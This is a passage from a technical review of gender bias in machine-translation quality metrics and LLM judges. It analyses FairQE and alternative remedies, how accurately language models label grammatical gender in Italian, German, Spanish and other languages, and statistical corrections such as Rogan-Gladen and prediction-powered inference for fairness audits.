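Neutral translations gained less. With COMETKiwi 22, the average neutral-to-gendered ratio over three languages rose only from 0.971 to 0.974. With MetricX 24 L, the average rose from 0.982 to 0.992, and the ratio stayed below 1 in each language.

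The better agreement with human raters may have little to do with gender. The LLM's prompt covers every kind of translation error, and GEMBA-MQM, which uses the same LLM without FairQE, agreed with the raters even more closely. The LLM also scored at most 38 of 100 segments. Jang and colleagues counted 176 LLM calls for the 100 segments. Detecting cues takes one call per segment, which leaves 76 calls, and each segment with a cue needs at least two of those.

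The researchers tested FairQE on ordinary text only for English–German. In a language that GPT-4.1-mini judges poorly, the same correction could make scores less accurate. FairQE would also cost about $950 per million translations, which is affordable for evaluating a system but expensive for filtering billions of sentence pairs from the web.

### How much of the gain is mechanical?

Mixing in any score that doesn't depend on gender moves the feminine-to-masculine ratio toward 1. Suppose the LLM in the example above also gives the masculine version 90. That version's final score is then 0.854, and the ratio rises from 0.952 to 0.964. A program that gave every translation 90, whatever its quality, would raise the ratio by the same amount.

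This dilution is probably too weak to explain all of the result with COMETKiwi 22, where the shortfall from 1 shrank by 57%. A constant LLM score could shrink it that much only with a weight of more than one-half, which requires a spread of more than 0.2 among the metric's scores. On GAMBIT+, COMETKiwi 22's masculine and feminine scores differ by only 0.01 on average.

The LLM score is not neutral either. When Jang and colleagues used it alone, the average ratio was 0.9832, slightly further from parity than COMETKiwi 22's. Mixing the two in fixed proportions would give a ratio of roughly 0.983 to 0.985, well below 0.9936.

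A weight that rises with measured bias can make the combined score less biased than either part if the metric and the LLM are biased on different sentences. Suppose the metric scores the feminine version 0.10 lower in one sentence and equally in another, while the LLM scores it equally in the first and 0.10 lower in the second. Each has an average gap of 0.05. In the first sentence, B is 0.5 and w is one-third, so the gap falls to 0.067. In the second, B is 0, so FairQE gives the biased LLM score no weight and the gap is 0. The combined score's average gap is therefore 0.033.

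Part of the gain could also come from errors that favor the feminine. Jang and colleagues describe one such error in Spanish translations of "all those adventurers". The LLM detected a gender cue when given the feminine *aventureras* but not when given the masculine *aventureros*, which Spanish speakers also use for mixed groups. The masculine version's score therefore stayed at 0.7605, while the LLM's score of 95 raised the feminine version's from 0.7467 to 0.8420. The ratio of feminine to masculine scores rose from 0.98 to 1.11.

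They present this as a failure, but it raises the average ratio. If about 7 in every 100 pairs had a lift of this size, these errors alone would produce the whole improvement with COMETKiwi 22. We don't know how often they occur. However, dilution cannot push a ratio past 1, so the German result of 1.0224 must come from one-sided lifts of this kind or from LLM scores that favor the feminine.

The same case shows a weakness in the bias measure. A final score of 0.8420 implies a weight of 0.47 and a spread of about 0.18. The masculine and feminine scores differed by only 0.014, so another variant, presumably a neutral one, must have scored much lower. The formula counts that gap as gender bias even if the variant scored low only because it was bad Spanish.

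If FairQE made individual pairs fairer, their ratios should also cluster more tightly around 1. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a pair's ratio from 1, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations for COMETKiwi 22.

| Target language | Standard deviation, before | Standard deviation, after | Typical distance from 1, before | Typical distance from 1, after |
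|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| French | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Italian | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Arabic | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| German | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Hindi | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

The typical distance from parity fell by more than half in Italian and by a quarter in Hindi. It barely fell in Spanish and French, and it rose slightly in Arabic and German. The average ratio in German is nevertheless almost exactly 1 (0.9993) because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

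The gain in accuracy on explicit sources is puzzling for a different reason. Suppose the metric scores the wrong version higher by an amount g, and there are no other variants. B is then 5g. Since w / (1 − w) equals B, the right version overtakes the wrong one only if the LLM scores it higher by more than g / 5g = 0.20, or 20 points, however small the metric's mistake. But the prompt deducts only 15 points for a critical error and 5 for a major one. The improvement in Hindi must depend on something else, such as several deductions per sentence, the overall judgment that the prompt also allows, or different weights for the two versions.

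Another experiment left out the variants and gave the LLM only the source, the translation and the detected cues. The average ratio was 0.9899, so more than half of the gain remained. Under the published formulas, the LLM would get no weight without variants because there would be no spread, so this version must have set the weight in some other way.

A simple control would separate the effect of dilution from the effect of the LLM's judgment. Researchers could replace every LLM score with a constant, such as 0.90, and run the same tests again. Any further improvement with the real LLM scores would come from the LLM's judgment.

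### Dependence on cue detection and one LLM

FairQE's performance depends on the accuracy of its cue detector. On German sentences with ambiguous sources, the detector was right in 67.0% of cases. It wrongly reported an explicit cue in 21.6% and found no cue in 10.8%. Average ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.01 in every group, which Jang and colleagues take as evidence that detection errors do little harm. But COMETKiwi 22's uncorrected ratio in German was already 0.9937, so there was little bias to correct, and Spanish or French would be a harder test.

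When the German source stated the gender, the detector was right in 91.1% of cases. Those sentences come from a test set designed to contain gender cues, so accuracy may differ in ordinary text.

Jang and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini in these roles. The same model finds the cues, writes the variants and judges the translation, so an error in how it handles gender in a given language could affect every stage.

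### Choosing a different metric

Switching to another metric can reduce bias as much as correcting the current one. COMETKiwi 22 without correction is closer to parity than COMETKiwi 23 XL with FairQE, and it needs no LLM. But its accuracy in Hindi is 17.8 points lower than that of the uncorrected 23 XL.

MetricX 24 XL avoids most of that trade-off. Without correction, it chose the right gender in Hindi 78.9% of the time, compared with 74.0% for COMETKiwi 22 with FairQE. MetricX's ratio of 0.9873 is less informative because converting its error scores pushes ratios toward 1.

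Developers should also test a metric in its intended use, since the reranking results did not follow the metrics' preferences on minimal pairs.

### Changing the training data

Retraining a metric addresses the cause of the bias directly, and the best evidence that it works comes from English. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) added small trainable modules, called adapters, to three reference-based metrics and left the rest of each model unchanged. Each training example contained two sentences that differed only in gender, such as "he" and "she", and a neutral reference. Training pushed the metric to give both sentences the same score, while a second objective kept its scores for ordinary text close to the originals.

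| Metric | Average score gap, before | Average score gap, after | Correlation with human ratings, before | Correlation with human ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 29.97 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| BERTScore (BERT-base) | 8.73 | 4.21 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| BARTScore | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.775 | 0.767 |

The gaps are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the correlations cover translation into English from ten languages. Retraining reduced bias with little or no loss of accuracy. But every reference in the gender test left gender open, so equal scores were always right, and the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained metrics could still detect a wrong gender. Retraining a QE metric this way would require equal scores for ambiguous sources and unequal scores for those that specify gender. Otherwise, the metric could learn to ignore gender.

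Similar training has also reduced bias in reward models. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), adding examples with gendered introductions to the training data made the models' choices depend much less on those introductions, while accuracy stayed similar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a similar method to reduce five style biases, including preferences for jargon and vagueness.

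The wrong examples could make the bias worse. Zhou and colleagues, who tested how judges react to statements such as "I am a woman", also used special examples to train judges to resist 12 kinds of bias. Before training, biasing cues reversed 26.9% of one 7-billion-parameter judge's correct choices. This fell to 10.8% after training with the special examples, and to 20.7% after the same training without them.

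After training, the judge was more accurate on texts with a biasing cue (77.4%) than on texts without one (72.1%). It may have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer, because cues such as fake citations and gender statements appeared in the worse answers in the training data. In the test, gender statements appear in the better answers, so the overall improvement may not apply to gender, and the judge could even have learned to distrust answers from people who state their gender.

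For translation metrics, the evidence on adding training data concerns errors other than gender bias. *MetricX-24* (2024) reports that training on artificial examples of known problems, such as missing text, made the metric better at catching them. The exception was translations that match the reference, which MetricX 23 recognized better. If Zaranis and colleagues are right that MetricX 23 comes close to parity because it recognizes professional translations, this difference may explain why MetricX 24 is further from parity.

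The amount of added data also matters. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) retrained COMET to detect wrong numbers and names. Agreement with human raters improved with 10% or 25% artificial data, then slowly declined with more. A modest share of gender pairs might therefore be enough, but no published experiment appears to have trained a QE metric on them.

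### Changing the prompt

FairQE's LLM score provides the only direct evidence on whether prompts can reduce the bias. GPT-4.1-mini's average ratio of feminine to masculine scores was 0.9713 with GEMBA-MQM and 0.9832 with FairQE's prompt, so the shortfall from 1 fell by about 40%. FairQE's prompt tells the model to ignore gender, but it also includes the detected cues and the variants and uses different deductions, so the instruction may account for only part of the improvement. Even with that instruction, the model scored feminine versions 1.7% lower on average.

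Newer models respond well to prompts about other biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, such as trusting fake citations. Warning Claude about fake citations raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. Warnings improved results in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and bias and slightly worsened them in seven. Asking the judge to criticize its own verdict and then reconsider improved results in 20.

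The benefit depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and a second comparison with the answers in reverse order. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Neither study tested for gender bias. Warning a judge about masculine bias could make it favor feminine forms, so a test would have to measure which gender any remaining gap favors.

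### Averaging over variants or judges

A simpler method would give all of FairQE's variants their average score. In the earlier example, the feminine, masculine and neutral versions would each receive 0.807. This would remove the gap for ambiguous sources without needing an LLM score, but a badly written variant would lower the score of the good ones. Because the ratio would always be 1, judging the quality of the scores would require other tests, such as agreement with human raters.

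Averaging would be harmful when the source makes the gender explicit, because the wrong gender would score as high as the right one. It therefore depends on accurate cue detection even more than FairQE does. FairQE's detector labeled 2.3% of explicit German sources as ambiguous, and averaging would turn all of those into ties.

Averaging over more sentences or more judges is a weaker remedy. *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out that a judge's systematic bias does not disappear with more test items and recommends combining different judges. But combining judges can cancel only the biases they don't share, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o3 all favored masculine translations.

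*VoirDire* (2026) addresses bias that judges share by editing surface features of a text, such as its formatting, while trying to keep its quality the same. It then uses the changes in the judges' scores to reduce the influence of those features on the combined score. This reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. Minimal pairs that differ only in gender could serve as the edits for gender bias, but *VoirDire* did not test them.

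## How accurately do language models label gender in translations?

In simple Italian sentences, a language model can tell masculine forms from feminine ones almost perfectly. Models are less reliable at recognizing gender-neutral wording and at deciding whether the source justifies a gendered form. In these labeling tasks, the user asks the model which gender a translation expresses, or whether it is neutral, rather than how good the translation is.

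Researchers use language models' gender labels to measure bias in translation systems and to check test sets such as GAMBIT+, so labeling mistakes can distort both the measurements and the checks. The models with published validation figures all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

### Labeling without a language model

WinoMT, the English test set behind the ACES occupation test, comes with an older labeling program that works in three steps:

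1. A word aligner called fast_align matches the English words to their counterparts in the translation, which locates the noun for the person's occupation.
2. The language-analysis library spaCy reads that noun's grammatical gender.
3. The program compares this gender with the pronoun in the English sentence.

One WinoMT sentence reads "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as *la governante*. The aligner should link the two words, and spaCy should label *governante* as feminine. Since the English pronoun is "he", the program would then count an error.

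If the program finds no gender, it gives the label "unknown". This can happen because the aligner picked the wrong word, the translation left the person out, or the Italian doesn't show gender. For example, *l'assistente* ("the assistant") is the same for a man and a woman. WinoMT counts every unknown as a mistake by the translation system, even when the translation is correct.

The accuracy figures that Manna and colleagues reported for Llama 2 and the two Tower models come from this program. It returned "unknown" for 9.4% of Llama 2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Counting every unknown as an acceptable translation would raise TowerInstruct's overall accuracy from 58.6% to 71.4% and Llama 2's from 48.9% to 58.3%, so TowerInstruct would still be ahead.

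Another older method searches the translation for the gendered words in a human reference, so it can't label a translation that uses a synonym. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024), the search found 42.0% to 77.1% of the relevant words in ChatGPT 3.5's translations of TED talks, depending on the language and prompt. The remaining words didn't count toward the gender accuracy score.

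Lee and colleagues therefore proposed having a language model check the gender forms without a reference translation, an early use of a language model as a gender labeler. They reported a high correlation with human judgments, but a correlation does not show which labels the model gets wrong. Later studies measured this more directly.

### Is the translation neutral?

Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues tested whether five models can recognize gender-neutral translations in Italian, German and Spanish (*An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, 3rd Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies, 2025). The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

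In the simpler task, the model gets only the translation and labels it "gendered" or "neutral". In the harder task, it also gets the English source and labels the translation "neutral", "correctly gendered" or "wrongly gendered". A gendered translation is wrong if the English source specifies no gender or a different one.

Each task has two prompts, both with eight worked examples. One asks the model to label only the sentence as a whole. The other asks it to list every phrase that refers to people, label each phrase, and then label the sentence.

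In one Spanish example, GPT-4o listed *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") and *se sientan estafados* ("feel swindled") as masculine and marked both as wrong because the English did not specify gender. It listed *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims") as neutral, since *víctima* is grammatically feminine but can refer to a person of any gender. It then labeled the sentence "wrongly gendered".

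The test used the human translations in mGeNTE, which has a gendered and a neutral version of each sentence, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right half the time in either task. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the accuracy when the model gave only a sentence label, and the second is when it listed phrases first.

| Two labels, translation only | Italian | German | Spanish |
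|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% → 84% | 88% → 91% | 79% → 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% → 76% | 51% → 83% | 51% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63% → 70% | 54% → 75% | 64% → 71% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 57% → 67% | – | 56% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56% → 66% | 52% → 74% | 54% → 72% |

| Three labels, source and translation | Italian | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% → 77% | 71% → 84% | 67% → 81% |
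| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29% → 75% | 48% → 82% | 47% → 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30% → 67% | 52% → 74% | 61% → 73% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 31% → 62% | 57% → 70% | 50% → 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28% → 61% | 37% → 65% | 37% → 69% |

(The first table omits Mistral's German result because part of the published German data duplicates the Spanish data. In the second, Mistral's 62% in Italian and 50% in Spanish are averages of the published subsets, which do not match the printed totals.)

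Listing phrases before labeling the sentence helped every model in every language, mainly because the models correctly labeled more neutral translations. When Qwen 2.5 72B gave only a sentence label, it classified almost every translation as gendered and identified 1.4% of the neutral German ones. When it listed phrases first, it identified 74.2% of them, but its accuracy on gendered translations fell from 99.9% to 91.2%.

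The most accurate way to separate neutral from gendered translations was to use the three-label prompt with phrases and combine its two gendered labels. With this method, GPT-4o correctly labeled 90.7% of Italian translations, 91.8% of German ones and 95.1% of Spanish ones. A classifier trained to recognize neutral Italian was 81.4% accurate.

GPT-4o was much worse at deciding whether a gendered form was justified than at recognizing one. When the English didn't specify gender, it recognized 90.2% of the gendered Italian translations as gendered but labeled only 51.9% as wrongly gendered. It accepted about 38% of them as correct, and about 37% of the Spanish ones. Since most of these forms are masculine, GPT-4o often approved the masculine defaults it was supposed to detect.

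Qwen 2.5 32B caught 90.3% of these unjustified forms in Italian, but it recognized only 47.3% of neutral translations and its overall accuracy was lower. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show which model is better for a particular purpose.

### Neutral translations written by models

In practice, a labeler will usually judge machine translations rather than human ones, so Piergentili and colleagues also tested the models on 1,080 Italian GPT-4 translations that were meant to be gender-neutral. Human experts had found 740 of them fully neutral. The other 340, which were gendered or only partly neutral, counted as gendered.

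With the two-label prompt that lists phrases first, GPT-4o recognized 93.8% of the neutral translations, but only 81.2% of the translations it labeled neutral were neutral. These figures imply that it labeled about 160 of the 340 gendered translations (47%) as neutral. Its overall accuracy was about 81%, compared with 69% for a program that always answered "neutral".

On the human translations, GPT-4o more often made the opposite mistake, labeling neutral text as gendered. The partly neutral translations probably explain the difference. A translation in which the system neutralized most references to people but left one masculine article or adjective is harder to label than one with masculine forms throughout. A system meant to write neutrally is likely to produce many such translations.

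In a separate check, Savoldi and colleagues compared two judges' labels with the annotations on 1,000 translations from their mGeNTE experiments. GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.87, while Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.85 and 0.80. A label's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores, weighting all labels equally. Both models' macro-F1 is about 0.05 below their accuracy, which suggests they did worse on the less common labels.

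GPT-4o is more accurate here than on the GPT-4 translations, but this set may be easier. The models Savoldi and colleagues tested often failed to write neutrally, and a translation that is masculine throughout is easy to label.

### Masculine, feminine or unmarked?

Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove compared a language model with the WinoMT program in a paper in the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). They had Llama 2 7B and TowerInstruct 7B each translate 500 WinoMT sentences into Italian. An expert linguist labeled the occupation noun in each translation as masculine, feminine or unknown, looking only at the noun and its article. "Unknown" mainly means the phrase has the same form for both genders.

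Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before answering, did the same task with two prompts. One contained only instructions, and the other added three examples of each label.

| Translations by | Labeler | Accuracy | F1, masculine | F1, feminine | F1, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | WinoMT program | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
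| Llama 2 | Qwen3-8B, with examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| TowerInstruct | WinoMT program | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| TowerInstruct | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| TowerInstruct | Qwen3-8B, with examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The two labelers are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. The WinoMT program uses "unknown" too often, which accounts for 41% of its errors on Llama 2's translations and 59% on TowerInstruct's. Qwen3-8B uses it too rarely and assigns a gender to phrases that don't show one. The published figures imply that the program recognized about 65% of such phrases in Llama 2's translations and 75% in TowerInstruct's. Even with examples, Qwen3-8B recognized only about 35% and 44%.

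Overall accuracy is high despite this weakness because only 11% to 12% of the translations belong in the unknown category. Qwen3-8B's accuracy would probably be lower in a language or type of text with more unmarked nouns.

The model applies Italian grammar inconsistently in its written reasoning. In Italian, *l'* replaces both the masculine and feminine singular articles before a vowel. But in one sentence with *l'assistente* ("the assistant"), the model first reasoned that *l'* stands for *la* and answered "feminine". When the prompt included examples, it correctly compared the word with *l'insegnante* ("the teacher") and answered "unknown".

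In another sentence with the same phrase, the examples had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B first correctly answered "unknown", then changed to "feminine" because the noun ends in *-e*, an ending many masculine nouns also have. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove also found cases where faulty reasoning led to the right label, so a correct label doesn't show that the model can apply the rule.

The second sentence shows a limit of the task itself. In it, the mechanic asked for the assistant *perché era l'unico che poteva aiutarlo* ("because he was the only one who could help him"). The masculine *l'unico* shows that the assistant is a man, but the labeler must ignore everything outside the noun phrase, so the right label for *l'assistente* is "unknown". A count of these labels would therefore miss some gendered translations even if every label were correct.

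One linguist produced the human labels, so the study can't show how often two experts would disagree. Disagreements should be rare, because Italian grammar determines the correct label in almost every case.

### Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch

GPT-4o agreed with people much less in a test that covered more languages. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote 510 English sentences that leave a person's gender open, such as "The clever assistant finished the work." DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the open-weight model EuroLLM 9B translated them into four languages. The researchers and GPT-4o each labeled the person in every translation as male, female or neutral, or marked the translation as an error.

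The table gives Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two labelers (1 is perfect agreement).

| Translations by | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Kappa again makes the agreement look worse than it is where one label dominates. About 80% of GPT-4o's Spanish translations were masculine, so if the judge used each label about as often as the humans did, a kappa of 0.68 means roughly 89% of the labels matched.

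Agreement also fell because the researchers labeled translations with wrong words or faulty grammar as errors, while GPT-4o rarely did. This probably contributed to the low agreement for EuroLLM, which made the most errors. Disagreements over this label concern translation quality, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o recognizes gender.

The Dutch result does concern gender, because GPT-4o labeled as masculine most of the occupation nouns that the researchers labeled neutral. Most Dutch occupation nouns can refer to anyone, and the researchers labeled them neutral if Van Dale, the main Dutch dictionary, lists them for all genders. GPT-4o's labeling resembles Qwen3-8B's treatment of *l'assistente*, but part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "neutral". Stating the dictionary rule in the prompt would show how much disagreement remains once the model has the researchers'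 definition.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that detailed work on gender bias still needs human annotation. They note that Piergentili and colleagues got better results with other prompts. The two studies used different texts and different labels, so their results don't contradict each other.

### Asking for bias instead of gender

*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect gender bias, which is a broader task than labeling gender. The paper defines gender bias as prejudice or stereotypes about gender roles, such as associating leadership with men. It is easy to check in a grammar book whether a noun is masculine, but whether a translation is prejudiced is partly a matter of judgment, so a model's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

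Gemini's answers serve mainly to check a simpler detector, which looks for names and listed keywords that appear in only the translation or only the reference. It flags a pair of texts if it finds any and the texts' similarity is below 0.75. Across all translations, it flagged 265 cases of gender bias and 798 of cultural bias.

The paper then treats Gemini's answers as "pseudo-gold", a substitute for human labels, and calculates the share of the detector's flags that Gemini confirms. This measures agreement between two programs, so it can't show whether Gemini is right, and it leaves out any bias the detector missed. The similarity threshold probably makes the detector miss many gender errors, because replacing *accademica* with *accademico* barely changes a sentence's overall similarity to the reference.

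People also labeled 1,439 translation-reference pairs for this project, and the paper uses their labels as the gold standard for automatic detection. Those labels are the right basis for judging Gemini, provided that the results for gender are separate from those for other types of bias.

### Are errors more common for one gender?

Most of these validation results combine masculine and feminine translations. Piergentili and colleagues separate sentences by whether the English specifies a gender, but not by which one. Hackenbuchner and colleagues give a single kappa for each system and language. A labeler could therefore have a high published accuracy and still make more mistakes on translations about women than on those about men.

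The paper by Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove comes closest to reporting errors by gender. It gives the share of Qwen3-8B's errors under each human label and how common each label is. Together, these figures give an approximate error rate for each label across the 1,000 translations.

| Human label | Translations | Errors, instructions only | Errors, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 630 | 4 (0.6%) | 5 (0.8%) |
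| Feminine | 255 | 9 (3.5%) | 7 (2.7%) |
| Unknown | 115 | 82 (71%) | 70 (61%) |

When the model mislabeled a masculine or feminine phrase, it almost always labeled it "unknown". Among 885 gendered phrases, it seems to have confused masculine with feminine about once when given only instructions, and never when given examples. Telling masculine from feminine is therefore the best-supported labeling task, although this evidence comes from one model, one target language and short, template-based sentences.

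The error rate was higher for feminine phrases than for masculine ones with both prompts and both translation systems. There were only 12 or 13 such errors per prompt, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, a count based on these labels would slightly understate the number of feminine translations.

Errors on unmarked phrases have a larger effect. With examples, Qwen3-8B labeled about 39 of the unmarked phrases in Llama 2's translations as gendered, and roughly 60% of those as masculine. These errors, on phrases such as *l'assistente*, make Llama 2's translations appear more gendered than they are.

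## What must a fairness audit check before it relies on a learned judge?

Before relying on a learned judge in a fairness audit, auditors must compare its labels with human labels to see how often it makes mistakes for each gender in each language. If the judge misses more errors in translations about women than in translations about men, a system that treats women worse can look fair. With enough human labels, auditors can measure this difference and correct for it.

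### How differential error hides a gap

Suppose an auditor tests a translation system on 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 about men, all of which state the person's gender. The system gets the gender wrong in 15% of the sentences about women and 10% of those about men. The auditor doesn't know these rates and asks a judge to flag the errors.

In this invented example, the judge's sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, is 60% for women and 90% for men. Its specificity, the share of correct translations it leaves unflagged, is 98% for both.

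| | Sentences about women | Sentences about men |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 150 | 100 |
| Errors the judge catches | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 17 | 18 |
| Total flags | 107 | 108 |
| Error rate the judge reports | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The 5-point gap disappears, and the judge's overall accuracy of 94.8% does not reveal the problem. The same judge could also create a false gap. If the system were wrong in 10% of cases for both genders, the judge would report error rates of 7.8% for women and 10.8% for men.

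### Correcting the reported rates

The judge's flags include the real errors it catches and its false alarms:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example:

Women: (0.107 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.087 / 0.58 = 15%

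Men: (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.88 = 10%

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and extend it to judgments with more than two categories. An audit would need this extension to handle masculine, feminine and neutral labels.

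The correction works only if the auditor uses separate sensitivities for women and men. In the example, the judge catches 180 of the 250 errors, a pooled sensitivity of 72%. Using that figure for both groups gives corrected rates of 12.4% for women and 12.6% for men, so the gap stays hidden.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can be badly distorted when it assumes a judge has the same error rates for both models. The paper compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected labels from Mistral Large, the judge, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49.

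The cause was a difference in J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the errors. Mistral's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and an audit can do the same for each gender. In the translation example, J is 0.58 for women and 0.88 for men, about as large a difference as in his biology test.

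Using the same correction for two models can be unsafe even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

### What the correction needs

**An audit needs human labels for each gender and language.** An error rate measured in Spanish may not hold in Italian, because the languages differ in which nouns and adjectives show gender. A judge can also do well on masculine and feminine forms but poorly on neutral ones, as Qwen3-8B did in Italian. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce bias in judges, warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the human-labeled data. Similarly, an audit that checks its judge only on masculine and feminine translations has no basis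 for correcting the judge's labels for newly coined forms that some nonbinary people use.

**The audit needs enough labeled errors.** It can measure sensitivity only on wrong translations, which are a minority. In the example, a random sample of 200 translations about women would contain about 30 errors. If the judge caught 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

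Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is exactly 0, and the interval is narrower than it would otherwise be because it is cut off at 0. An auditor should calculate the width for the rates in the audit rather than assume 200 labels will be enough.

The judge must have the same error rates on the audited text as on the text that people labeled. Suppose its sensitivity for women is 60% on the labeled text but only 50% on the audited text. The measured translation error rate would then be 9.2%, and the formula would correct it to 12.4% instead of the true 15%.

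The main risk of using test sets such as MT-GenEval to measure a judge's sensitivity is overestimating it. These sets supply hundreds of translations with the wrong gender, so the auditor doesn't have to search for errors. But a clean, deliberate swap of gender may be easier to catch than a real system's mistake, which can involve one wrong adjective in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Combining human and judge labels

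Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to use a few human labels to correct many machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to give valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the machine makes its predictions. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, the auditor measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human one in a random sample. In its simplest form:

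PPI estimate = judge's rate on all texts + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 10.7% of all translations about women. In a random sample of 400, people find errors in 14% and the judge flags 10%. The estimated error rate is 10.7% + (14% − 10%) = 14.7%. This is slightly higher than the human rate because the judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the whole collection, which suggests the sample contains slightly too few errors.

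If the judge is inaccurate, this simple version can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its labels are less informative.

The next table gives each method's approximate 95% margin of error in measuring the 5-point gap from the example. The margins are calculated from the standard variance formulas, assuming the judge labels a very large number of translations. An audit can rule out equal treatment only if its margin is below 5 points.

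| Method | 200 random human labels per gender | 400 random human labels per gender |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±4.6 points |
| Judge, corrected with sensitivity and specificity | ±6.1 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI with the best weight | ±4.3 points | ±3.0 points |

With 200 labels per gender, only PPI would typically detect the gap. Because the judge is less accurate on translations about women, PPI would save only 45% of the human labels needed for a given precision, compared with about 72% for translations about men. An efficient audit would therefore collect more human labels for translations about women than for those about men.

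Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested PPI on six WMT datasets to measure the quality difference between two translation systems. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human scores brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those based on human scores alone.

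They also found that scoring both systems on the same sentences almost always gave more precise results than using different sentences for each. A gender audit could use pairs of source sentences that differ only in whether the person is a man or a woman. The usual significance test for PPI can produce too many false positives when samples are small, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a more reliable alternative.

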